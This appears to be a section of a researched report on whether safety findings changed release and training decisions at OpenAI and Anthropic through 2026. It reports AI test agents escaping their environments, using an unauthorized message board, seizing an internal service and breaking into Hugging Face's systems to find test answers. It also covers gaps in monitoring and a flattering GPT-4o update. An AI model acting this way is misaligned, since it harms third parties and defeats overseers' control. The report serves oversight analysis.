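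Brundage advised executives and the board directly, so he could see whether advice reached them. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find that controversial. He also told colleagues that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. If Brundage was right, the main obstacle in his area was deciding what to do about a message the leaders had already heard and largely agreed with, not getting it to them without someone softening it. Because his judgment concerned a future technology, they could agree with it and keep releasing current models without contradicting themselves.

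Brundage was less happy with what he could say outside the company. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but the constraints had "become too much" for him.

David Robinson worked closer to launches than Leike or Brundage. Some headlines called him OpenAI's safety lead, but Bloomberg described a narrower job, leading transparency work on the safety team, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He led the safety reports for 12 launches, so he would have known what the tests found and how rushed the work was, but he would not necessarily have been present when executives made the release decision.

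In his October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, Robinson attacked OpenAI's practice of "iterative deployment", in which the company releases models, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that the method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as the systems become more capable. Defenders of the method usually argue that real use exposes problems laboratory tests would miss, and that it is better to find them while models are still weak. Robinson's point about scale is a good reply, because trial and error works only while the company and everyone else can recover from the errors.

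Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices. He blamed a culture that favored "perpetual sprints" (quoted in LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits*, 2026). In the passages quoted in the press, he does not identify a warning that executives overruled. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Constantin notes that OpenAI shelved a launch the same week because the model had failed the company's safety tests.

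After three and a half years, Robinson was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, partly because the company had grown by nearly 1,000 people in the year to October 2024 alone. But when most of a safety team is new, few of its members remember what the company promised at earlier launches or which warnings turned out to be right.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told the Journal that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Journal reported that the information had allegedly gone to an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI did not say what the information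 was.

According to the open letter by Korbak and colleagues, Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, while it investigated how OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Balesni also worked on that investigation and tested models for misalignment, meaning goals or behavior their developers did not intend. Wang helped lead the program that writes safety cases.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The company denies this and maintains that they broke clear policies.

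The researchers write that they acted within "the working norms of the time", while OpenAI refers to its policies. Both accounts could be accurate if staff had grown used to sharing more than the written rules allowed. In that case, OpenAI had grounds for discipline, but the researchers could fairly object that the company had tolerated the same conduct a month earlier. An outsider would need the written rules and a description of what the three shared to judge whether dismissal was proportionate.

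OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control such material. Records of a model breaking into another company's servers could help an attacker, and details of an unreleased model are very valuable to competitors. But OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, which METR could hardly do without hearing from the staff who understood the systems. OpenAI also wrote the disclosure rules and judged whether its staff had broken them, even though the investigation concerned its own failure.

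The episode shows that it matters whom a safety team may tell, as well as what it may see. If managers overrule a finding, an outside evaluator can still take it to the public or the board. This takes longer if researchers have to worry about being fired for sending a chart through the wrong channel, even if no manager wants to suppress the chart. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say their former colleagues now face that uncertainty.

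OpenAI kept working with outside evaluators afterward, and its November agreement with METR and three other organizations put the rules for that work in writing. Written rules should protect employees better than informal practice did. They also give OpenAI more control over what is shared outside the company, because less depends on the judgment of individual researchers.

In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety for a time, over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* summarizes The Information's report, which came after an internal power struggle and described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. OpenAI has dismissed safety staff over their handling of information both when they belonged to a well-known safety team and when they worked under the research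 chief.

### Other explanations for the record

Departures and reorganizations are good evidence of conflict inside OpenAI, but weak evidence of which findings determined its decisions. Safety staff can all leave even though a launch committee followed their advice, or stay happy for years while it ignores them. In their public statements, Leike, Brundage and Robinson criticize OpenAI's priorities, preparation and pace, but they do not document a case in which a particular test result would have changed a launch if the team had been placed elsewhere in the company.

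People who leave are also unrepresentative of staff, since someone who thinks the system works has less reason to resign and write an essay about it. Those who stay may be satisfied, or they may need the salary or believe they can do more good inside. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition, Pacing the Frontier, that 394 OpenAI employees signed, so concern about the speed of development extends well beyond the people who quit.

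OpenAI's pace changed along with the placement of its safety teams. In April 2025, according to Obsolete, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days. A spokesperson disputed the description and said the company's safety practices remained rigorous. By July 2026, Chen was telling staff about a much faster training cadence. If OpenAI left more findings unheard in 2026 than in 2023, the shorter schedule could explain it even if the teams' placement had no effect.

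OpenAI's leadership was also changing as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Business Insider counted 12 executives who had left in 2026 by August, TNW reported. One source told Axios that the exits were an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*). Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July. That month OpenAI also merged safety with research, lost its head of safety systems and, according to the Financial Times, split up Preparedness. Nobody outside the company could separate the effects of those changes, and people inside might not be able to either.

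A safety team's weakness or its leader's frustration may also cause a change in the team's placement, rather than result from it. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment after both its leaders had resigned, and it broke up AGI Readiness when Brundage left. In both cases, the weakness or frustration came before the change. A separate team that lasts only as long as one respected person runs it probably got much of its influence from that person.

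### Safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also place many of their safety researchers near the people who build the models. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science as part of Anthropic's research, but in 2025 the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, belonged to its policy division. In 2024, Google DeepMind's safety and alignment organization included both people studying long-term dangers and the group responsible for the safety training of its Gemini models. Anthropic has also had protest resignations. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic training models rather than testing their safety. "Neither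 company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, as LADbible reports. Protest resignations have therefore come from companies with different arrangements, and from people who train models as well as safety researchers.

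## Cases in which a safety finding met a planned release or training run

Resignations show that some safety staff were unhappy with their company's priorities. To learn whether a safety finding changed what a company did, we need cases in which a specific finding concerned a planned release or training run. Outsiders can follow nine such cases at least in outline, seven at OpenAI and two at Anthropic.

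### Four decisions from 2022 to 2025

In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies' joint safety board was supposed to review such models first, but Microsoft went ahead without its approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in June 2024 and said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had.

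On paper, this board had more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has now, since it had the right to approve models. But nobody asked for its approval, so the review that might have produced a finding did not happen, and there was nothing to overrule. "Unheard" is the closest of the four outcomes.

In 2024 OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, the first big test of the company's new Preparedness Framework. Testers had one week for their evaluations, despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post article in the Sun Journal. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A representative of the Preparedness team told the Post a week had been enough, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed".

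In April, the team's representative agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a clever arrangement because OpenAI could have acted on a finding without canceling the launch. OpenAI never had to use the fallback, so nobody knows whether its leaders would have kept to it. The leaders overruled the complaint about the schedule, though the company held back some audio and visual features to continue its safety work.

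On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days later, when users complained. A week after the release, the company explained that its automated tests and a trial with some users had gone well, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could count against a launch, and it overruled the testers. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

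The testers' finding reached the people making the decision, but it was an impression, and the quantitative results were favorable. Having the testers report to someone else would not have made their evidence quantitative. In response, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behavior could block future launches even when the evidence for them was not a test score.

A month later Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It released the model on May 22 with stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude needed, including filters on dangerous answers and tighter security for its weights. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, then part of the policy division, tested models for such abilities, and company policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The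 outcome was "conditions added".

Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under its ordinary safeguards. This is good evidence that the finding led to the other model's stricter safeguards, because a company that wanted stricter filters for some other reason would probably have applied them to both models. The finding triggered the rule, but Anthropic could still decide what the rule required. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to stop certain thefts by insiders.

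### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The models were looking for answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI never intended to release the research model responsible for most of the activity, so a review of planned launches would not have covered it.

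OpenAI had already missed several warnings. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company writes that in late May an internal team noticed that an agent (a model that works through a task by itself) was using an unauthorized message board, and that agents had reached the internet against the rules of their tests. OpenAI has not named this team or explained where it sat in the company.

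On June 27 a security monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using a message board, but advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an internal service failed, security staff found that agents had taken control of it. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on July 7. The leaders handling the July 5 alarm did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Agents were back on the internet within a day.

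Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI began investigating on July 19 after another alert, and the next day it linked its own models to the break-in. It then stopped the tests, locked away the research model and delayed its most advanced training runs.

Two employees had also given a more general warning months before the attack, emailing executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. The employees told the New York Times that no extra security measures followed, in a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*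 (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who had the finding | What happened next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees, who emailed executives | Executives told them the tests had to move quickly | Overruled |
| Late May | An unnamed internal team | Leaders handling the July 5 alarm did not know its significance | Unheard |
| June 27 | Staff on call | They let the test continue | Overruled |
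| July 5 | Security staff | They repaired the system, and tests resumed two days later | Conditions added |
| July 19-20 | Security staff | OpenAI stopped the tests and delayed training | Held back |

All four outcomes occurred at OpenAI within a few months, under the same published rules. The company responded more strongly as the damage became easier to see. Its staff knew about the message board by June 27, but nobody stopped the tests permanently until the agents had broken into another company.

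OpenAI executives answered the two employees, so "overruled" is more accurate than the Times headline's claim that the company ignored them. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Clearer rules for passing on a warning might have helped the team that noticed the agents in May, but they would not have helped the two employees, whose warning had already reached people with the authority to act.

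### Why the May finding did not travel

The team found the problem early enough, in late May, six weeks before the break-in. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that a manager softened the finding or that builders hid it from inspectors. The people who had seen the agents' behavior seem to have treated it as a different kind of problem than the people who handled the July alarm did. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that such behavior may not fit the usual categories of safety or security and may need staff from several specialist teams.

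The usual arguments about placement are little help here, because the finding had to pass from one team to another. A separate safety unit might have reported it to the board without telling the security staff who were repairing the system, and an embedded team might have told only the researchers it worked with. Either way, the company would have needed someone whose job was to collect and compare odd observations from different teams.

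Even incident responders did not share what they knew. On-call staff identified the message board on June 27, eight days before the leaders of the July response failed to recognize its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

OpenAI also ran the tests without many of the safeguards it used in its customer products. Removing some of them made sense, because a model that refuses to hack will score badly on a hacking test even if it is dangerous. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that reads what the model is doing and alerts a person when something looks wrong. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests.

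OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That estimate relies partly on hindsight, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors, but a day's notice would still have been valuable. Months earlier, the two employees had complained that tests were poorly monitored.

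The new response plan sets out which behavior staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. OpenAI describes the last of these as clarifying decision rights, which suggests that it had been unclear who could make those decisions. OpenAI also says it is centralizing its response to such incidents, only weeks after it reportedly split up its Preparedness team. The two changes are compatible, since one team can coordinate emergencies while others do the testing, but OpenAI evidently still saw a need to centralize some work.

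### The review by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the incident. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days at the company, according to METR's summary on beSpacific, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They published 91 pages on how the agents had behaved and cooperated. They wrote that OpenAI had not removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

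The review concentrated on July 7 to July 13. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood reviewer, notes that OpenAI chose those dates, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a review of only that week. That week began on the day the tests resumed, after staff had already failed to connect the warnings from May, June and early July.

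The reviewers could therefore learn much more about what some 1,200 agents did than about why people at OpenAI had not stopped them sooner. What the public knows about the failed escalation comes mainly from OpenAI's own account and the emails that employees showed to the New York Times. OpenAI was fairly candid in admitting that an internal team saw the behavior in May, but its account omits who was on that team, whom they told and what those people did.

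One commenter on the forum version of the review blamed OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted reviewers to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Such a board can usually study the weeks before a crash as well as the flight itself. In this case, most of what an outsider would want to know about where the safety team was placed happened in the equivalent weeks.

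Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had worked on the investigation. WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three also feared the company would retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denies having abandoned it.

### The Astra slowdown

Some outside experts thought in July that OpenAI's framework already required it to halt development, because the attack looked to them like the work of a model at the Critical level for hacking (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed but noted that the wording left room for dispute. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have involved the most severe ones.

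OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models had met the standard, but it did shut down the research model, which achieved part of what a formal ruling would have required. The dispute shows how much a written rule depends on who classifies the model, because OpenAI's duty to halt starts only when OpenAI decides that a model has met the standard, or might have.

OpenAI took that step with a different model, Astra, which had played no part in the attack. After several days of tests, the company concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It announced this the next day, citing the test results and the judgment of experts. It paused internal work on Astra, except where that work met stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

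On August 18 OpenAI revealed a two-week halt in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It was also keeping its largest planned run on hold. The dates do not support attributing all of this to the Astra finding. OpenAI later wrote that the two-week halt followed the Hugging Face incident, and its staff were already describing a slowdown before the Astra announcement. At a security conference that week, one of them said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios.

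The hold on the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, probably had both causes. It ended on August 28, once OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place. The Astra finding led most clearly to narrower changes: OpenAI paused Astra work that fell below the new security standard, added monitoring of Astra, and limited who could use its hacking abilities after release.

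In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, Forlini (2026) reports that a company spokesperson similarly gave two reasons for the delay. The spokesperson said Astra was some weeks late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took more time to make the launch safe, but did not say how many weeks each reason accounted for.

On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and, in the same post, judged its safeguards good enough for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model on September 3, first to a limited set of organizations. The release came four weeks after the finding. Only a small group responsible for protecting critical systems, including the US government, got the model's full hacking abilities.

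OpenAI had also trained Astra to resist misuse. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, which helps explain why OpenAI did not rely on refusals alone.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also lists an alignment evaluation that can block a model's use inside the company. Because the test result can block use, it may matter even if the team that runs the test has little influence. The rule's value depends on who sets the passing score and who can grant an exception.

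On the scale used for these cases, OpenAI first held Astra back and then added conditions. The evidence is fairly strong that the finding determined at least the conditions. OpenAI's own framework called for safeguards at this level, the company added the new monitoring requirement for Astra as soon as it had the finding, and the limits on release matched the danger it had found. OpenAI also paused research that customers could not see, and wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays".

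Slowing down also put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted a few days earlier that its safety measures were sound enough for it to keep going. Both companies were preparing to go public. That gives a company reason to release an impressive model soon but also to avoid a second scandal, so the planned offering does not clearly explain the delay.

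It is harder to tell how long the finding delayed the release, because OpenAI had not published a planned launch date that outsiders could compare with September 3. The limits on Astra's hacking abilities may also have had a commercial purpose. OpenAI sells its models to companies that defend against hackers and, Forlini writes, sees those sales as a critical source of revenue. Giving trusted security customers the best version first reduces the danger and gives those customers something valuable.

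### Who decided to slow down

OpenAI's announcements about Astra use "we" and don't name who made the decision. Under its rules, Sam Altman or a delegate makes such decisions. Altman publicly defended the slowdown, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if models' abilities were outpacing safety work. He therefore probably approved it, but none of this shows who proposed it or whether anyone objected.

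OpenAI told Fortune in July that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face incident, so the committee was probably paying close attention when the Astra results arrived. *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary published by 凤凰网, reports that employees told the New York Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, while Altman was less involved. These accounts don't establish who could have kept the Astra work going.

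The testers' place in the company is almost as unclear. They reached their conclusion about a week after OpenAI reportedly split up the Preparedness team, and a few weeks after the company merged safety with research. They may have been the same people as before, with new managers. If so, we can learn little from the finding about how well the new arrangement will work once those people have left.

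OpenAI seems to have decided on the pause without a government order. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release. But the administration was developing a process for reviewing models before release and had briefed some companies on it that week. OpenAI may have expected officials to ask about Astra's hacking abilities and decided to act first.

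Only the outlines of two other OpenAI decisions from 2026 are public. In July the company said it had paused a model before release because the model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In September it announced that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, 凤凰网 reports. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved a launch around then because a model had failed safety tests, and this was probably the same model.

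The September decision could be the clearest case, because OpenAI canceled a release instead of delaying or limiting it. To judge it, outsiders would need to know which tests the model failed, how badly, and whether the company had other reasons to skip that version, such as a better model that was nearly ready.

### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had faced a similar choice four months before the Astra announcement. On April 7, 2026, it announced that it would limit its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because of the model's hacking abilities. It was the first AI company to limit a new model this way, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026). In June it released a safer version, and its head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being "deliberately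 more conservative".

Anthropic has not made clear who decided to limit the model. If it still shared such decisions the way it did in 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer took part in this one. Two months earlier, the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company can therefore hold a model back without having publicly promised to, although it is harder to predict whether it will do so again without such a promise.

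The decision also had commercial advantages. Axios reported the same week that OpenAI was finishing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners, so the two companies were already moving toward the same market. Limiting access also helps a company that lacks the chips to serve everyone. No public evidence shows that a chip shortage drove Anthropic's decision, but outsiders would need to see its earlier launch plans to rule that out.

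### What the nine cases have in common

The table lists the cases in order, with what outsiders know about the people involved.

| Case | Finding | Who found it, and where they sat | Who decided | Outcome | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | None, because the safety board had not reviewed the test | Nobody | Microsoft | Unheard | Former employee |
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | The schedule left too little time for tests | Employees, including safety staff | OpenAI's leaders | Overruled; some features held back | Leak |
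| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The model's behavior seemed slightly off | Expert testers; place unknown | OpenAI; no person named | Overruled, then withdrawn | Company, after complaints |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help with weapons not ruled out | Frontier Red Team, in the policy division | Chief executive and scaling officer, under the policy | Conditions added | Company |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Advanced hacking ability | Not disclosed | Anthropic; no person named | General release held back; conditions for chosen companies | Company |
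| Hugging Face warnings, up to July 2026 | Agents breaking the rules of tests; weak monitoring | An unnamed team, two employees and security staff | Executives and staff on call | Unheard or overruled until July; held back after the attack | Company and leaks, after the attack |
| Model that posted to GitHub, July 2026 | The model left its test environment | Not disclosed | OpenAI; no person named | Held back | Company |
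| Astra, August-September 2026 | Critical hacking ability not ruled out | Testers, soon after the reported split of Preparedness | OpenAI; no person named | Held back, then conditions added | Company |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Probably failed safety tests | Not disclosed | OpenAI; no person named | Held back | Company |

How a case became public is closely related to its outcome. Companies themselves announced every decision to hold back a whole model. Outsiders learned of the overruled and unheard findings from a former employee, leaks, or a company explaining something that had already gone wrong. A company has good reason to publicize its restraint and little reason to mention a warning it rejected if no harm followed. Leaks are biased the other way, because staff whose managers listen to them have nothing to leak.

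We therefore can't use the table to estimate how often safety findings decide the outcome. It also has only nine cases, which is too few, and none from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. More findings are probably in dispute now. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* reports that staff at both companies spoke to Axios in November. They said new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused managers of putting the AI race ahead of safety, according to the article. The public does not know what happened to their warnings.

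The cases also provide very little evidence on how separate and embedded teams compare, because companies seldom disclose where the people who made the finding worked. Claude Opus 4 is the best-documented exception. Its testers worked outside the research division, but an officer who had a say in the decision also backed them, so their separation from the builders may not explain the outcome.

Scandal and government pressure could explain much of OpenAI's restraint in the summer of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face had embarrassed the company, and in June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, which was too late to cause the pause on Astra but could have influenced the conditions on its release.

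Companies sometimes act on a safety finding without a recent disaster to push them. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview before the attack on Hugging Face and before the government's action in June, and it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 a year before that. However, both examples come from Anthropic and concerned releases, whereas the neglected warnings at OpenAI concerned internal tests, which customers never see.

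The clearest comparison is between OpenAI before and after the attack. Two employees asked for better monitoring of models during tests, and executives told them that the tests had to move quickly. A few months later, the company required such monitoring for its most capable models, accepted a large bill for computing power and stopped some training for two weeks. Safety staff had gained no new vote on launches in the meantime, and critics thought the July merger had weakened them. The biggest change was that the danger the employees described had led to a public attack on another company.
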